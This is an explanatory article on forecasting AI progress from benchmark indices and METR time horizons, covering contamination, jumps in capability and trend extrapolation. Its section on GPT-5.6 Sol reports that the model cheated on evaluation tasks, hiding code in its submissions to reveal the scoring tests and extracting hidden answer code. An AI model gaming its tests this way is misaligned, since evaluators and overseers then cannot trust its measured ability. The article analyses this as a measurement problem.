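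Astra's mathematics and software scores are six points apart, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year, while the general index rose by nearly 50 points from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2. Specialisation of this size hardly affects a trend covering several years, but it could easily reverse the order of two leading models or make a forecast for a narrow milestone wrong by some months. Someone forecasting the Automated Coder, for example, would do better to follow the SWE-ECI than the general index.

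The choice of benchmarks is a more serious worry, because it affects the trend as well as the ranking. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that AI may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The weights are also partly accidental. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the Rosetta Stone method would give its questions about twice the influence.

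Other test suites give somewhat different results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes its own index, had GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, while the ECI had GPT-6 Astra two points ahead, a gap too small to count as a disagreement. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 206 tasks from 11 fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design and finance, and left out fields such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall even though they judged it bad at software engineering. A suite that gave more weight to software would have given it a lower score.

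Scores can also rise without an increase in ability. *Contamination* occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Developers can also tune a model to the style of a popular test, or publish only its best results. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. Epoch kept 20 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned, as a private holdout set. It still accepts that tuning probably inflates some scores. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this tuning. If so, those models are further behind than the index suggests.

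Using many tests protects well against contamination in one of them. If leaked questions raise a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, that result alone overstates the model's ability by about 5 points on the capability scale. Averaging it with nine clean, equally informative results reduces the error to about half a point. This doesn't work when a developer tunes a model to most of the popular tests, because most of the results then overstate its ability. If developers do this more each year, the measured trend will also be too steep.

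### How well the index predicts other results

A single capability score per model does account for most of the differences between models on a typical well-covered benchmark. Ho and colleagues compared the benchmark scores their method predicted with the actual ones. The average R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But these benchmarks had already been used to make the estimates, so the figures show how well the method summarises its data more than how well it predicts new results.

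Time horizons provide a harder test, since METR measures them on separate tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had tested, then checked it on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. Part of this fit must come from the passage of time, because newer models do better on nearly every measure, which makes the measures correlate with one another. Single benchmarks have the same advantage, but most predicted time horizons less well. Among the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

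AI companies evidently find the method useful. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, says the company uses it to assess internal models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes a version that Anthropic publishes, which adds the company's private benchmarks.

All of these successes involve predicting results on one test from results on others. They don't show how well a model will do work that nobody has turned into a test. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch's standard for an employee.

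## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is measured in people's working time, so it provides the human reference point that the ECI lacks. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents tend to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than carrying out any single step, which is why METR chose to measure tasks by their length.

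### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, so nobody has to judge the solution. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

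METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These people have about five years' experience on average, and a task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours, because two is double one and half of four. An ordinary average would give 2.5 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

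The model attempts every task six times. It works inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR first adjusts the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks. After the attempts, reviewers look for cheating and check that no limit on the run kept the model from finishing. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

With these results METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

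ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

- p is the chance that the model succeeds.
- t is the time that people need for the task.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 0 and p is 50%.
- β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

The ECI uses the same kind of curve, but it estimates a test's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR uses how long tasks take humans. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by repeating the fit many times on randomly redrawn task families, tasks and runs.

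Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an assumed slope of 0.6. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, so the model has a 35% chance of completing a 20-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 40-hour one. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Since ln 4 is 1.39, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than 10 hours. That makes it about a fifth as long, because 2^2.3 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about two hours. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability on 10-hour tasks has to wait for the horizon to double another 2.3 times, which takes about nine months if each doubling takes four months.

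The answer depends on the slope. With a slope of 1, the same model would have an 80% horizon of 3.8 hours. METR estimates a separate slope for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models better predicted results left out of the fit on 11 of 12 measures. If models do share a slope, they all have the same ratio between the two horizons, and the 80% horizon adds nothing to a comparison between models.

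Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. On the example curve, the 99% horizon is only three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but METR hasn't tested it.

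### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 10-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

A model's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance on any one task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

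The people METR timed were also new to the work. An employee who knows a company's code can often finish a task much faster than a newcomer, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore fall well short of a day's work by an experienced employee, even in software.

The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs AI could do, though people mistake it for that. According to METR, a horizon of eight hours, a full working day, doesn't mean that AI could take over any job one day at a time, partly because agents do worse on messier tasks, which are closer to most real work.

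### Horizons in other fields

METR found similar exponential growth in horizons in fields outside software, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

A gap of that size could put other fields years behind software. If the horizon is 12 hours in software and 100 times shorter in another field, the other field's horizon is about seven minutes. Reaching software's present level would take 6.6 doublings, which is a little over two years at four months per doubling and almost four years at seven months. It would take longer still if developers put less effort into that field. Because the trends are similar, it is reasonable to expect growth elsewhere, but the software horizon is of little use for predicting when another field will reach a given level.

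### The estimates from 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported the seven-month doubling time described earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had the longest horizon, at just under an hour. METR added new models through the year, and by December Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also corrected or removed tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The table gives horizons in minutes. The row for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the revision, uses the estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

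| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Range for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 720 | 318–3,960 |

The old models' horizons fell and the new models' rose, which made the trend steeper.

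| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figures for the whole period barely differ because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and kept their old estimates. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from about five and a half months to a little over four, which METR thinks is probably because the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The same AI systems seem to improve at different rates depending on the tasks. The new rate is just inside the old estimate's range of 129 to 211 days, but this understates the change. METR points out that the range allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions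 have 155 in common.

The choice of tasks cannot explain the whole speed-up, though. In both versions, the doubling time is shorter for models since 2023 than for the whole period, and shorter still for models since 2024. The evidence that growth has become faster is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

Time Horizon 1.1 was soon too easy as well. By February the horizon of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The chart then did not change for six months. METR had already listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published horizon. It publishes estimates only when it is confident in them and warns that they are not a complete record of the most capable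 models.

METR resumed the chart on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier collection. It also adds open-ended tasks that need judgement, on which models still perform worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

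That is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent rates in Time Horizon 1.1, so growth had apparently not slowed. As a rough check, going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or a similar rate of about four months each, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Some news reports obscure how much the rate has changed. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but the chart showed seven.

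### Why long horizons are uncertain

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the upper part of the curve, so the result could be far too low or far too high. This saturation problem explains why the range for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

Even at lengths the collection covers, the small number of tasks limits precision. If a model passed half of 31 unrelated tasks of about the same length, and the slope was 0.6, chance alone would leave its horizon uncertain by a factor of more than two in either direction. Time Horizon 1.1 doubled the number of long tasks, which helped cut the top of the range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

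The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the other 26. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are estimates too. Timing four attempts at a single 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and many attempts might fail.

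If the time estimates for long tasks were twice as long as they should be, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about six hours instead of 12. The average doubling time between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 would lengthen only from 4.6 months to 5.2, but between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 it would lengthen from 3.3 months to 4.6. Errors of this kind have little effect on the long-run trend, but they could account for much of an apparent speed-up over the latest year.

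*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how much errors in the human times affect the results. METR treats each human time as exact, although it often comes from only a few people. Allowing for this uncertainty made the ranges around the horizons 14% wider. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the average. If three people finish a task in about three hours and a fourth gives up after eight, METR counts it as a three-hour task, which makes the task look easier than it is. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28–47%.

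ErnestScribbler also tried a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. This moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. All these changes affected the doubling time by less than 10%.

The reanalysis does not account for one possible error that could affect the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need. The newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks, so they would be underestimated, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

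Human time may also be an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the amount vary, and their version predicted held-out results better. They found that each doubling adds a similar amount of difficulty over most of the range but hardly any between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

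GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so most of the doublings between them fell in this easy stretch. Some of the rapid growth after 2023 may therefore have needed less improvement in AI than the chart suggests. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the rise from one hour to 12 falls entirely outside it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they find that the time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty overall. But the data provide almost no information about doublings beyond a week, so it would be unwise to assume they will be as hard as the earlier ones.

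The scaffold also affects the measured horizon. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, it tested five models on the same tasks with both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR found that only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and every new horizon fell within the old range for that model. The scaffold is a minor source of error in the trend, but it can affect a comparison between two similar models.

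### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

A model can also pass a task without doing the work. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It normally marks such attempts as failures, which made little difference while cheating was rare.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

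The model's estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. Marking them as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure. The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

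Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success can overstate ability, because finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. METR counts cheating as failure, which is the better rule for estimating how much useful work a model will deliver, since an employer gets no value from a faked solution. But METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so different wording could change a model's measured horizon without any change in what it can do.

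METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR said their review changed none of its conclusions.

METR based that conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are sensible evidence about a single model when direct measurement fails. But a judgement that assumes the trend has continued is not evidence that it did, so forecasters can learn almost nothing from GPT-5.6 Sol about whether horizons were still doubling at the expected rate in mid-2026.

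## Jumps in capability

Trend forecasts assume that capability rises along a known line, but some new models are well above it. Forecasters disagree about whether such a *jump* is noise, a one-time gain, or the start of a faster trend.

### Measuring a jump

Researchers at AI Impacts express the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated in 2020, amounts to

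size of jump = (new level − last level) / earlier rate − time elapsed

In their example, a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. The rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as a time horizon, the time the rise would have taken at the old rate is the old doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings.

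*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 historical trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one jump that put them ten or more years ahead of trend, and 12 had a jump of at least a century that clearly broke with the earlier data. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. Progress in AI was much smoother. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and the best chess programs were never more than about four years ahead of theirs.

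These figures depend heavily on how fast the earlier trend was. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, so almost any large improvement would have equaled centuries of earlier progress. AI is improving so fast that its jumps have to be measured in months. At 15 ECI points a year, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, about three times the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2.

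The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the accelerating curve that fits the earlier warships better. A forecaster who expects AI progress to accelerate will therefore find fewer jumps in the same data than one who expects a straight line.

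### How a jump changes the forecast date

Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and the threshold is 37.5 points above the latest model's score, which is 30 months away at that rate. Two months later, a company releases a model that scores 7.5 points higher. That is six months of progress in two months, so the jump is four months. How it affects the forecast depends on how later models score.

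| After the jump | Threshold reached | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at the old rate from the new level | Month 26 | 4 months earlier |
| The rate doubles | Month 14 | 16 months earlier |
| Progress pauses until the old line catches up | Month 30 | None |

Progress has sped up after some jumps and stalled after others. In 1987 a new material raised the highest temperature at which superconductors work from about 30 to over 90 kelvin, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before. After the Great Eastern was built, no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

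The rate of progress can also change without a jump. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. But GPT-4 Turbo, which was released that month and took the lead, scored less than a point above the previous best model.

Some jumps are only apparent. If a company releases a model every two years, each one looks like a leap even when its research advances steadily, so the formula subtracts the time elapsed. A coarse score can also make steady progress look like a jump because it hides partial gains. In the extreme case, the score stays at zero before it rises. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats this case separately because any gain would equal infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate of zero.

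Gradual progress can also produce a real jump when it crosses a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly far enough. The first intercontinental missiles brought a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks people could have predicted from the trend in rocket speeds. A forecaster who follows only the record would miss such a trend.

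### Aschenbrenner's projection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a widely read 2024 forecast on the leaps between GPT models. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he counts orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, of growth in *effective compute*. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms.

| OOMs gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
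|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a primary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expects another five OOMs, a 100,000-fold increase, to bring another leap of the same size. That could produce models that match experts with PhDs and can do all the work of an AI researcher. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to think. These would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

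Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude of growth in four years exceeds the trends behind it. He puts the growth of training compute and of algorithmic efficiency at about half an order of magnitude a year each, which gives four in four years. The fifth requires training runs that he calls only plausible.

A more basic objection is that the sample is tiny. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 give only two steps, and the first was unusual because OpenAI went from a small experiment to a whole data centre. GPT-3 used about 75 times as much compute as GPT-2, which came out only a year earlier. The two steps can show that more compute helped a great deal in the past, but they are too few to predict how much the next five orders of magnitude will help.

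School ages also don't provide a scale for measuring AI capability. Lawfare calls the comparison between GPT-4 and a bright high-school student a leap of faith, and Aschenbrenner concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". The forecast depends on this comparison, because nothing else in it connects five OOMs to the ability to do a researcher's job. GPT-4 beat most high-school students in exams, but it had no long-term memory and could not learn a summer job as many of them do. A later AI could improve as much again on exams and still lack abilities that a researcher needs.

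By late 2026 the projection looks accurate about the size of the leap but less accurate about its cause. Training compute has kept pace. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 24 times as much as GPT-4, whereas growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have given 14 times. But compute alone doesn't explain which models did best. GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much as GPT-4 and scored 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, on a speculative estimate, and scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.

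Much of the difference came from training models to reason, which Aschenbrenner had classed as unhobbling. He predicted that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their errors, and that letting them think for the equivalent of months might be worth three orders of magnitude more training compute. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year. The prediction was good, though it came from the part of his argument that he found hardest to quantify.

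Time horizons suggest that the second leap has already happened. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. If GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person a working week, its horizon is more than 400 times as long as GPT-4's, although METR tested the two models on different tasks. No model is a remote colleague yet. Hong found in November that the best models still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2027, and Lifland and colleagues also expect AI researchers that can replace the best humans by then.

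### Emergent abilities

Counting OOMs is useful only if abilities improve steadily with scale. Wei and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On dozens of tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, models did about as well as guessing up to a certain scale, then improved sharply.

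In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues traced many of these gains to the scoring rule. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, its score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the sudden jumps disappeared. Aschenbrenner relies on this result and adds that OpenAI found a smooth trend in GPT-4's coding performance over a millionfold range of compute, once it chose a suitable score.

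The scoring rule may not explain every jump. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. Mertens and colleagues, however, found mostly gradual gains on workplace tasks.

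Sudden gains therefore seem more likely on a single narrow task than on an average of many, which is a reason to base long-range forecasts on an index. But partial credit isn't always the right way to score. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, so an ability that improves gradually can become useful suddenly.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI found that no model since has led for more than 98 days, and that the median lead has been about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two interpretations: GPT-4 was exceptional when it came out, and competition has become much fiercer since.

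Scores are a better measure of how exceptional GPT-4 was than the length of its lead, which also depended on how fast rivals moved. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-3.5, which came out a year earlier, at 118.6. That gain of 7.2 points is slightly less than the 8 points a year that was normal then, so by this measure GPT-4 was not a jump. But most people first encountered GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT in November 2022. Counted from then, the same gain took less than four months and looks like a jump of about seven points.

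Some evidence points the other way. Claude 3 Opus scored less than a point above GPT-4, so the record hardly moved for a year, as one would expect if GPT-4 had arrived early. The data are too imprecise to distinguish between these accounts, because the 90% interval for GPT-4 is 18 points wide, equal to more than two years of progress at the time.

GPT-5 had the opposite reception when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Some users were disappointed by how little it improved on existing models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes this to more frequent releases, not to a slowdown. GPT-5 scored only 1.3 points above the previous leader, o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The trend implied a gain of about 2.4 points over that time. But GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, and it would have looked like an enormous leap if OpenAI had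 released nothing in between. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a unit of progress. The much less celebrated o1-mini had already covered half of that gap.

Epoch AI also found that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's and considered this consistent with the longer trend. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5 arrived about four months early. On METR's revised tasks, its time horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, which puts it more than nine months ahead of the trend since 2019 but three months behind the faster trend since 2023. Most of the apparent jump therefore comes from a speedup that began before GPT-5. Measuring any new model against an outdated trend will make an earlier speedup look like a jump by that model.

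### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models. That line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd similarly read Anthropic's chart as showing six months of progress in two.

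Todd also noted that outside estimates on Epoch's scale put the model at about 161, roughly on trend. A reader of his post pointed out that these estimates and the measurement they seem to contradict both rest on Anthropic's data. The outside estimates only convert Anthropic's scores so that other companies' models can be compared with them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. On general capability, Mythos Preview was a substantial jump for Anthropic but a small one for the field. Anthropic compared it with its own earlier models, which Todd notes had been lagging on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 157.9 a month before. At 15 points a year, the record should have reached 159.3 by 7 April, so Mythos Preview's score of 161 was only about six weeks early. Sixteen days later, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3.

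The jump may have been larger in coding and agentic work. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more such tasks, and that they matter more for speeding up AI research. The index suggested a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, which METR could not confirm because its tasks were too short.

Todd considers four explanations.

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
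- Anthropic increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it could not keep repeating. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger.
- The model had learned general skills that would make progress on long tasks accelerate.
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd found the first two most plausible. Only the last two would imply that faster progress should continue.

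Anthropic's attempt to estimate a new slope shows how little can be inferred from one model. Progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.3-fold, to 67 points a year, if it began with Opus 4.6, one release before Mythos Preview. At 67 points a year, the record on Epoch's scale would have risen by about 40 points in the seven months to November. It rose by only about 13, from the estimated 161 to Fable 5.2's 174.

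The smaller speed-up is harder to rule out. The record rose by about 5 points in the five months to September, slightly slower than the old trend, which suggests that Mythos Preview had brought some progress forward. It then rose another 8 points in two months. That would be a jump of about four months, although Epoch's new method for calculating the index may account for part of the rise.

The effect outside the benchmarks was abrupt. Anthropic had announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organisations were already using it for this. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of that rise must reflect how hard the partners were looking. But it also fits the example of the transatlantic flight, where a modest advance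 crosses a threshold and has a large effect at once. A forecaster interested in cybersecurity would have learned little from the general index.

### Predicting the next jump

One jump is weak evidence that another large one will follow. In the AI Impacts data, 14 of the 20 trends with at least one jump had two or more. But only two of the 12 trends with a clear jump of a century or more had a second. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump, so even these rates may be too high for AI.

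Jumps seem to be connected with changes in the rate of progress. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had sped up or slowed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. It also doesn't show that most jumps change the rate of progress, since the 38 trends contained 88 jumps and many of those may have had no such effect.

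The cause of a jump is a better guide than its size to whether the next model will also be ahead of the trend. A one-off increase in spending gives little reason to expect this, but a new training method that developers can keep scaling up, as with reasoning models, gives more. If the cause is unknown, the next few leading models are the best test, especially if they come from more than one company.

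Until those models arrive, a forecaster can assign a probability to each possibility. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the four-month jump begins a doubled rate of progress, a 40% chance that it is a lasting rise with progress continuing at the old rate, and a 40% chance that it only brought progress forward. The expected shift is 0.2 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 0, or about five months. The doubled rate is the least likely outcome but contributes two-thirds of the shift, so the forecast depends mainly on how probable it is.

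## Extending the trend line

To predict from past measurements when AI will reach a given capability, a forecaster has to assume a curve. Forecasters usually fit a straight line to either the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line through the logarithm means the horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon doubles every D months, the wait until it reaches a target is

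t = D × log₂(H\* / H₀)

where H₀ is the present horizon and H\* is the target. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September 2026 was about 40 hours, and Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. That is 50 times as long, and log₂ 50 is 5.6, so the target is 5.6 doublings away. The wait is 20 months at the latest rate, which gives May 2028. At the seven months of METR's original trend it is 40 months, which gives the turn of 2030.

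The table shows the wait in months for other targets. The middle rate is one doubling every 131 days, which METR (2026) found in January for models released since 2023.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.3 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| Five years (10,000 hours) | 8.0 | 29 | 34 | 56 |

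The choice of doubling time moves the date by seven months for month-long tasks and by more than two years for five-year ones.

These waits are for 50% success. With a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, reaching the same horizon at 80% success takes another 2.3 doublings. Daniel Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder, a one-year horizon at 80% reliability, is then 7.9 doublings away, and even at the faster rate the trend would not reach it until early 2029. Kokotajlo's group expects the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A constant doubling time could give that date only if the threshold were much lower, so the forecast depends on the trend getting steeper.

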